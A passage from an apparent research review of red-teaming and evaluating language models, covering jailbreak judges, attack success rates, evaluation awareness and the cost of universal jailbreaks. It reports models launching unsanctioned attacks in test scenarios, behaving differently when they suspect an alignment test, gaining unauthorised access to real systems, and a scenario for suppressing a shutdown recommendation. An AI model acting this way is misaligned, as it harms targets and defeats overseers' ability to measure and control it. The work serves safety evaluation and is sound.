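| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
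| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A score of zero can have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if an attack looked easier. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of 200 runs it ran out of room for text before the exercise ended.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. In the replays of the July incident, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, and its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that such awareness generally led models not to attack.

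If Mythos 5.1 attacked 60% of the time when it suspected nothing and never when it recognised the test, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs for recognition alone to explain the fall from 60% to 0.3%. Some of the improvement may therefore be real, which would also fit the newer models' stated concern about scope and harm. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and one that knows the test's purpose may give the reasons testers want to see. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Repeating the comparison with scenarios that neither the old nor the new models recognise would provide better evidence.

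### When a model thinks nothing is real

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Although a model has a reason to behave well when it suspects its alignment is being tested, it may see no harm in attacking targets it thinks are simulated.

In 89% of the 100-scenario test runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overestimate how often it would attack real people. However, the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and a model can be wrong about what is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected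 them to the internet.

Models sometimes mistake ordinary work for a test too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during internal use. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This is sensible for deciding whether a weakness exists, but it doesn't make the rate measured in a test a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

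### Varying the features of a scenario

Testers can measure which features of a scenario affect behaviour, and which make a model suspect a test, by changing each one independently. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI study, varied 12 features across 11 scenarios and 23 models, and collected 628,653 samples. The features included a threat to the AI, a conflict between its goals and people's, human review of its actions, and the amount of irrelevant material. In one scenario, an AI assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

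The researchers chose the settings at random and estimated each effect with a logistic regression. If *P* is the chance that the model does something unsanctioned, the formula is

log( *P* / ( 1 − *P* ) ) = *b* + *c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c₁₂*,

where *b* is a starting level for that model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature's setting. The quantity *P* / (1 − *P*) is the odds. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 20% to 33%, because the odds go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2. It raises a rate of 1% to only about 2%.

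Giving a model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, was among the changes with the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour. When either change had a clear effect in a particular model and scenario, it increased such behaviour 92% of the time. Instructions to reason inside the SCRATCHPAD_REASONING tag, which is common in published alignment tests, had a small effect on the most capable group of models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have learned to act differently when the tag is present.

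They also applied the method to the three Claude 4.5 models' remarks about testing. Goal conflict and threats at most doubled the odds of a remark, even though the scenarios often discussed them at length. Whether people would review the AI's actions, and whether those actions would work, mattered about as much. Adding irrelevant material had only a modest effect. Removing one obvious clue may therefore do little to hide a test.

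Goal conflict makes models misbehave more, but it also makes the Claude models more likely to suspect a test. If suspicion makes them behave better, the measured effect of goal conflict on their behaviour is smaller than the true effect.

The absolute rates in this study don't apply to ordinary use. Early versions of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. They tested the revisions on random combinations of settings and models to avoid favouring any one feature.

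### Generated and hand-written scenarios

Model-generated scenarios aren't necessarily more realistic than hand-written ones. Souly and colleagues found that standard Petri could invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they gave their version a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools modelled on Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from their version less test-like than those from standard Petri 74% of the time.

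Petri can also go back and try a different approach when a model says it is in a test. This reduces the number of such remarks in the final version of the conversation, but may favour conversations in which the model recognises the test without saying so. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor with current models. They report how often the remarks appear in the final version, in any version and on average across all versions, so that discarded attempts still count.

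For short prompts, Donnelly and colleagues' results for the original Qwen3.5-27B allow a rough comparison with real use. The model suspected a test in 14.0% of its replies to HarmBench's hand-written requests and 9.5% of its replies to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The gap is small, and some WildChat users may have been testing a chatbot too.

Adding a jailbreak can make a model more likely to suspect a test. On a set of harmful requests called SG-Bench, jailbreaks raised the rate of such suspicions from 13.0% to 29.5%. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak called AIM made little difference: the rate was 7.5% without it and 6.5% with it. A stronger attack may therefore get past a model's refusals but also alert it to the test, which could partly cancel out the attack's effect.

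None of these experiments compared hand-written and generated versions of the same requests, so they can't show which look more like tests in general. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, generated conversations were hard to tell from real use when their tasks came from real work, but easy to recognise as tests when the same simulator created an opportunity for sabotage.

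## How stronger attacks can overstate vulnerability

Scoring mistakes can make a model look more vulnerable than it is, and stronger attacks create more opportunities for them. A search for effective prompts collects many more replies than a fixed list does, its prompts draw out stranger text, and it often keeps whichever reply scores highest. Each of these makes it more likely that the results will include a failed attack that the judge scored as a success. Some of the gap between fixed and optimised prompts may therefore come from scoring errors.

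### Judges and attacked replies

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether that accuracy holds when the replies come from models under attack. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used five methods: repeating the plain request, two gradient-guided searches, refinement by another model, and Best-of-N, which sent slightly garbled versions of a request up to 10,000 times.

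People labelled 6,642 of the replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 or above counted as harmful. The scale measured compliance rather than usefulness, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's own classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Changing the threshold for "harmful" didn't solve the problem. Combining the judges didn't either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong answer.

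These accuracies are lower than a judge would get on a whole test, because people labelled only replies that had passed the first judge's filter. Suppose a judge correctly classifies all 900 plain refusals in a test, but only half of the 100 replies that look harmful. Its accuracy is 95% on the full set and 50% on the replies that look harmful. The lower figure matters more for an attack success rate, since every reported success comes from replies that look harmful, but it doesn't mean the judge is useless. Because of the filter, the study also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

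The paper contradicts itself on how often the first judge was right. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. It also reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts. If the counts are correct, almost four in five of the replies the first judge flagged were harmless.

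The researchers corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful. In the comparison the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision can overcorrect when the attack makes many attempts. If the judge flags five replies to the same request, and each has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%, but multiplying by precision would give 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its success rates by estimating the chance that at least one flagged reply was real. The rates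 dropped considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still did much better than a single attempt. Its success rate often fell less after the correction, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies.

### How false alarms add up

Write *f* for the share of safe replies that a judge wrongly flags. If a model gives *n* safe replies to a request and the judge's errors are independent, then

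at least one false success = 1 − ( 1 − *f* )ⁿ.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 100, the probability of at least one false positive on a request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that never failed would therefore appear to fail on almost two thirds of the requests. Real failures under repetition follow the same formula, with the model's failure rate in place of the judge's error rate. A tester would see the success rate climb with the number of attempts whether the failures were real or the judge's mistakes.

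The table shows the chance of at least one false success for several error rates.

| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

In practice, a judge's errors are rarely independent. A judge that misreads one garbled reply will probably misread similar ones, and some requests may never draw a reply that confuses it. The totals will then be lower than in the table, just as real failures add up more slowly when a few requests account for most of them.

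Good judges do much better than chance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Judges probably did worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* largely because every harmless reply in that study had already fooled one judge. But even a 3.9% error rate is too high for a long search. If errors were independent, 25 failed attacks would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

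An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues roughly separates real from false successes. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, none succeeded. They then collected 100 replies per request and counted a request as successful if any of them was judged a success. The measured success rate was 100% with a program that looks for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model following a detailed scoring guide. One of the researchers read the replies and arrived at about 42%.

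The manual figure is informal, and the model is old and small. Still, more than half of the successes counted by the phrase-matching program appear to have been false, and many of these were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The rise from 0 to around 42% appears to have been real.

### Judges that miss real successes

Judges can also understate an attack's success. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that sort replies into categories such as compliance and evasion. These judges tended to label compliant answers as evasive, especially when the attack used a fictional or past-tense setting. This lowered the reported success rate more than twentyfold. In one set of replies, the small judges found no successes where people and larger judges found many. A small judge's labels could still match a leading model's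 on nearly four fifths of the replies, because most were refusals.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set of three automated evaluators matched human judgments on 89.0% of 600 replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber-security. False alarms were less common, at 7.6% for chemical threats and under 3% in the other areas.

How these two kinds of error combine depends on how often the attack really works. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single attempt. If *α* is the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

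reported rate = *c* × *α* + *f* × ( 1 − *α* ).

Suppose a judge catches 76.4% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 3% of failed ones, which is close to the leaderboard's figures. It would report a 3% success rate for an attack that never works and 39.7% for one that works half the time. The two errors cancel when the true rate is about 11%, so the judge overstates vulnerability below that rate and understates it above. False alarms therefore most distort the low success rates found on well-defended models.

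A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time on each of two models, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first model, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both models, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

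The same can happen when a tester compares plain requests with attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe replies across eight open models from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models appeared safer under attack. The paper's possible explanations include judge errors, real robustness, and models misunderstanding the altered requests. It also found that its judges tended to call safe replies unsafe.

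### When two success rates are comparable

A perfect judge wouldn't make every comparison fair. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define the probability that an attack success rate estimates:

- the success criteria, which set out what counts as a bad reply
- the distribution of goals, meaning the kinds of harmful request and how common each is
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access, resources and number of attempts

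Their first requirement for comparing two rates is conceptual coherence, meaning it has to make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however large the sample. The second requirement is measurement validity, meaning each rate has to be a good estimate of its probability.

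One of their examples of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B, which reported an 89% success rate for a new attack that varied the settings for random word choice and 31% for gradient-guided search. But the new attack could choose among 392 replies per request, while the gradient search had one. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

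A test can be invalid because of its requests as well as its judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, some of which ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests in the political activities category, and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

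In one reported case, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under fixed rules for what counted as a success, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

These requirements apply only to claims about rates, since a single harmful reply that someone has checked is enough to prove a weakness.

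### One attempt and many on the same model

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the counting rule matters by sending 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2. They tried 49 settings for the randomness of word choice and collected 49 replies per request in each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% in nearly all the settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts was much higher, and it rose as word choice became more random.

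More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. If a request's chance rises from 0 to 5%, the single-attempt average barely changes, but the request now has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

Both rates are valid, but the higher one better estimates what an attacker who can retry will obtain, provided the judge's errors haven't accumulated. A fixed list is scored on one reply per prompt, while a search is scored on the best of many replies, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference between their rates to better prompts.

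Repeating the plain request is a simple control that can be hard to beat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent those 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random word choice, 83% succeeded at least once. In the study that published the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent, which probably helped all the methods.

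Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna and found that which one succeeded more often depended on the limits placed on each. A fictional template succeeded 32% of the time with one reply per request, while a rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies. When both could use up to five replies, the template succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

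Some of the evidence for automated search already answers this objection, because GPT-Red benefited from feedback even when the number of attempts was equal. The study of prompt optimisers did not control for the number of attempts.

Using one judge to pick the best reply and another to score it is a partial remedy. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this in the experiment on Llama 2. They first had the final judge pick the best of the 49 replies, then had a separate scorer pick it and the final judge decide whether it counted as a success. Success rates were only modestly lower with the separate scorer. However, the scorer and the judge had the same kind of training on similar data, so they may have shared many errors.

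### Empty jailbreaks

A reply can comply with a harmful request and still be useless to the person who asked. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. They report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most of the replies were empty or incoherent.

Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 replies from four models for how far each jailbreak had succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that looked for refusals scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, and several language-model judges scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high. HarmBench's classifier and the judge that Souly and colleagues built were each only 0.01 too high. Their judge gives a refusal 0, and otherwise averages two ratings for how specific and how convincing the reply is.

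Translation attacks can still make models look more vulnerable than they are. Nguyen and colleagues tried four languages with few speakers online, including Scots Gaelic and Zulu, on three small models. The refusal-matching program counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the highest rate among eight attacks, while the judge with the detailed guide counted 2.7%, the lowest. In 31 of 50 final replies, Vicuna had merely translated the request back into English.

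Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. This loss is hard to measure on dangerous requests because judging a weapon design, for example, takes an expert, and nobody may know what the same model would have written without its safety training.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both difficulties by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They took Llama 3.1 models, used instructions or extra training to make them refuse mathematics or biology, and then applied eight jailbreaks. Looking only at the questions that a jailbroken model answered, they calculated

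jailbreak tax = ( original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy ) / original accuracy.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the question lowered accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance lowered it very little. An attack's success at getting answers didn't predict how good the answers were. Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse math problems reworded to be about bombs or drugs. Two attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

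### What stronger models lose

The largest model in that study, Llama 3.1 405B, lost about as much performance when jailbroken as the smaller ones did. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, since an attacker would do the same.

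With a jailbreak, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. In the table, the number before each arrow is the accuracy in percent without a jailbreak, and the number after it is the average with one.

| Model | Hard science (GPQA Diamond) | Biology knowledge (WMDP) | DNA cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 |
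| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, long reasoning | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

Jailbroken Opus 4.6 outperformed non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. The most effective automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

The two studies' results differ on whether stronger models lose less, but the studies tested different attacks and different models. The rewriting attacks that did the most damage in 2025 can drop part of the question when they reword it. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, which keep the question intact as long as the model can decode it. Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not, which explains part of the trend.

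Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because guessing gets 25% right on four-option questions like those in WMDP. Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its raw score on biology knowledge, but almost half of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.6 with long reasoning lost 2% of its raw score and about 3% of its advantage over guessing, so the conclusion about stronger models still holds.

Jailbreaks may reduce the quality of a model's work more on long tasks than on short answers. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training open-ended biology tasks that required tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the question sets. The attacks had been adapted quickly from single questions, and a determined attacker might adapt them better. Testers can no longer assume that a jailbreak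 ruins short answers from strong models, but the loss on long tasks may still be large enough that a success rate based on compliance would overstate what the attacker gets.

### Results that survive these objections

A program can check the traces that an agent's actions leave. Xiong and colleagues relied on such traces, so neither a lenient judge nor a loss of capability can explain why their automated search beat the fixed injection. Repeated attempts may explain part of its lead. CAISI also counted tasks that the agent completed when it measured an increase from 11% to 81%.

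Checking actions helps only if the judge examines their effects. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people compared records of agents' actions with the verdicts of two automated judges. The reviewers agreed with the first judge in 94% of cases and with the second in 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a success although the required effect never occurred. Half of each sample consisted of reported successes, so about 12% of the first judge's reported successes and 4% of the second's were false.

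Among the text-based results, the large increases are the most reliable. The experts who checked Golchin and Wetter's judge found far too few errors to explain most of the increase that the rewritings produced.

Small increases need more caution. Zhou and colleagues used four rewordings of each request. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies and its errors were independent, about 4% of safe requests would look newly unsafe. The measured shares ranged from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that error rate, false alarms could account for most of Flash's share but less than half of Pro's.

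Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments used the model's own word probabilities instead of a judge's ratings of its replies. Their finding that the worst prompts in a large collection are far more dangerous than typical ones therefore doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

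## Designing a red-teaming programme

No single test corrects every cause of underestimation, so a thorough programme combines several. It starts with a fixed set of test prompts as a baseline, then adds rewording, search and human attackers one at a time, so testers can see how much each contributes. Suppose a company is about to release a chat model and wants to know how easily someone could get it to help with fraud or computer crime.

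### From threat model to baseline

The company first writes down its threat model. The attacker is one person with a paid account who sees only the model's replies. They can spend $500 and 20 hours practising, then make ten attempts at the request they care about before the company blocks them. The company also defines a failure as a reply that gives practical help, so that everyone scores replies by the same standard. Its testers collect 400 harmful requests, randomly choose 200 for developing attacks, and hold out the other 200 for measurement.

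Next, the testers run the held-out requests as a fixed suite. When they send each request once in its standard wording, the model fails on two of the 200 (1%). When they send each one ten times, it fails at least once on six (3%). An attack that uses ten attempts therefore has to succeed on more than 3% of the requests to show an improvement over simple repetition.

To find out how much the wording matters, the testers write three more versions of each request. When the model replies once to each of the four versions, it fails at least once on 12 requests (6%). It fails on only four (2%) when it replies four times to the standard wording, so most of the rise comes from the rewording rather than the extra replies. The testers also send harmless requests in the same styles, because a later fix might make the model refuse those too.

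### Developing attacks within a budget

The testers then run an automated search on the 200 development requests, with 50 attempts at each, to look for prompts that nobody thought to write and fit them to this model. Each attempt costs 4 cents in total for the attacking model, the target and the judge, so the search costs $400, which the attacker could afford. The testers fix the budget in advance, because people who can stop a search at any time may stop when the result suits them.

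The search succeeded at least once on 70 of the requests (35%), according to its judge, but the company shouldn't report this as the model's failure rate. The search had 50 attempts per request instead of ten. It also developed its attacks using these requests and this judge, so its success rate may be lower on other requests or with a different judge.

Human attackers may think of methods that the search misses, and they don't need advanced mathematics. Willison (2025) notes that Microsoft's red team tested 100 generative AI products and found straightforward prompts more important than the gradient methods it had used on older systems. The imaginary company hires ten red-teamers for 20 hours each, for $10,000 in total. They find nine working attacks, seven of which use methods the search already found. The testers group all the attacks by method and keep the best one from each of ten groups,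 since ten versions of the same trick would tend to fail on the same requests.

### Measuring the attacks

The testers now stop changing the attacks and run each of the ten once on every held-out request. An attack that exploited some detail of the development requests will succeed less often on these. The judge used in the search flags at least one of the ten replies for 76 of the 200 requests (38%).

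Some of the failures found by the search may be scoring mistakes that it learned to exploit, so the testers score the replies again with a judge that the search never used. This judge flags 66 of the 200 requests. People read the flagged replies and confirm a failure on 58 requests (29%). They also read the replies to half of the other 134 requests and find two failures that the judge missed, which suggests it missed about four in total. The company reports the confirmed 29% and adds that the true rate is probably nearer 31%.

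Finally, the company reports success against the number of attempts. The table shows the share of held-out requests with at least one confirmed failure.

| Method | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording, repeated | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Four wordings, one reply each | 1% | 6% | not tested |
| Ten attacks, most successful first | 18% | 25% | 29% |

A fixed suite with one reply per request would have given a failure rate of 1%, while the attacker in the threat model could succeed on about 29% of the 200 requests (95% confidence interval about 23% to 36%). Repeated attempts account for little of the difference, because ten attempts with the standard wording succeeded on only 3% of requests.

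Developing the attacks cost $10,400, but someone who copies them can make ten attempts for about 20 cents. The company should report both costs, because the development cost no longer deters attackers once somebody publishes a working attack.

These steps would miss hidden behaviours that the testers hadn't thought of, and they wouldn't show whether the model had recognised the test. Investigator agents can help find hidden behaviours, and scenarios based on real use make a test harder to recognise.

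### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Published evaluations use parts of this procedure and report different numbers. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. It looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

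FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them public. It rewrote the techniques instead of copying published prompts, because companies tend to block the exact text of well-known jailbreaks while the underlying methods still work. The techniques allow hundreds of millions of combinations, of which FAR.AI tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

To save money, it tested each combination in three stages:

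1. Try eight requests from a domain, and continue if at least four succeed.
2. Try 24 new requests, and continue if at least half succeed.
3. Try all 72 requests in the domain, and call the jailbreak universal if at least 75% succeed.

The first stage rarely discards a good attack, since one that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing it. The 72 requests in the last stage include those from the earlier stages, so it isn't a pure held-out test, but most of the requests are new.

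The table shows how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | 1,000 random combinations | 500 expert combinations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. A random search can therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled person would achieve. The expert mostly succeeded against the same models and in the same domains as the random search. But both had to use the same 67 techniques, so this doesn't show that people and programs find the same weaknesses in general.

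The average cost is simply FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI also estimated what one attacker would pay to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak:

cost = price per attempt × average attempts per combination × combinations tried before one succeeds × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker tries every combination eight times, and one combination in ten does well enough to justify another 95 attempts. That averages 17.5 attempts per combination, or about 88 cents. If one combination in 100 is universal, finding one costs about $88. If the successful combinations are so similar that only half should be counted, the estimate doubles to $175.

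The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak outside biology ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. In biology, the estimate is above $14,200 for both models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak for this model in biology.

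The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is a statistical lower bound for someone who keeps drawing combinations from the same pool. It is a poor guide to attackers who use other methods. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, although it acknowledges that fixed attacks often stop making progress against the most robust models. The test is therefore least informative about the worst case for these two models.

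FAR.AI also ran a baseline without jailbreaks, sending each request ten times. Half of the 360 requests stated a harmful purpose openly, while the other half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests and with none of the openly harmful ones. Fable 5 complied with none of either type, but a filter blocked every request before the model could answer. The baseline therefore measures Fable 5's filter rather than the model's own training.

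### The chance of success in one attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more models, including newer ones. In December 2026, its tests of whether models help with chemical and biological weapons each included 54 models. The tests use both single prompts and longer conversations, and Gray Swan reports the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%.

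Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that they don't end up in training data. This should help them stay useful for longer than public ones, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts are fair or the scores are correct. The developer still receives the prompts if a test runs on its own servers.

New attacks come from public competitions run by Gray Swan, which has held 19 since September 2024. In the latest competition, held in November 2026, success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's because the competitions count every message from a participant as an attempt, so someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation has a success rate of 10%.

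Red-teamers vary greatly in skill. In competition figures covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants, about 26%, broke any model. If a company picked ten red-teamers at random from such a group, it could expect only two or three of them to have succeeded. It would do better to hire people with a record of success.

### The drop under attack

MLCommons, an association that develops shared AI benchmarks, compares a model's behaviour with and without attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define

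resilience gap = share of safe replies to ordinary prompts − share of safe replies under attack.

In one study, 39 open-weight models received 1,200 prompts on 12 kinds of harm, first unmodified and then with public jailbreak methods applied. The average share of safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model's score fell, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade.

A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. Prompts about sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.41 points, because many replies were unsafe even without an attack. They also had the lowest share of safe replies under attack, 52.87%. The average also gives every jailbreak method equal weight, so adding ineffective ones makes a model look more resilient, although a real attacker would choose the methods that work.

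Errors by the judge make the 20-point gap hard to interpret. On a test set that covered all the attack methods, the judge labelled 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe and 17.1% of unsafe replies as safe. At those error rates, a score of 60.07% would mean about 81% of the replies under attack were safe, which is more than the score without attacks. But the same error rates can't apply to ordinary prompts, because even a perfectly safe model would then score only 70.3%, which is less than the score without attacks. The judge must make fewer mistakes on ordinary replies, so an unknown part of the drop comes from the judge doing worse under attack.

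Goel and colleagues call this version a draft and say that the judge isn't accurate enough for a final one. The average drop was smaller in the later version 1.0 of the benchmark, at about 7.6 points across eight open models.

The imaginary company's model would get a different result from each of these designs. If 160 of the 2,000 replies to its ten attacks were failures, the average success rate per attempt would be 8%. The share of safe replies would fall from 99% to 92%, a resilience gap of 7 points. FAR.AI's method would find no universal jailbreak, because the best attack works on only 18% of requests. All of these results are consistent with a 29% success rate for someone who tries all ten attacks.

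### A renewable suite made from attacks

Running a new search against every model is expensive, and it makes comparisons difficult because each model faces different prompts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose running the searches once and turning the results into a shared suite:

1. Take a list of harmful requests. They used 200 from HarmBench.
2. Run existing attack methods against a few "development models" to produce a large pool of prompts.
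3. Try every prompt on all the development models.
4. Keep the prompts that work on the most models, and send the same ones to every model in the evaluation.

The researchers used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four attack methods for single-message prompts. The table compares suites on ten other models. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their attack success rates don't overlap.

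| Suite | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Most successful prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

Choosing prompts by their success on the development models raised the average attack success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%, without searching against the evaluated models. But the most successful suite was the worst at telling the models apart, because most of its prompts worked on most of them. It also left out more than a fifth of the requests. Choosing prompts separately for each request lowered the success rate but avoided both problems.

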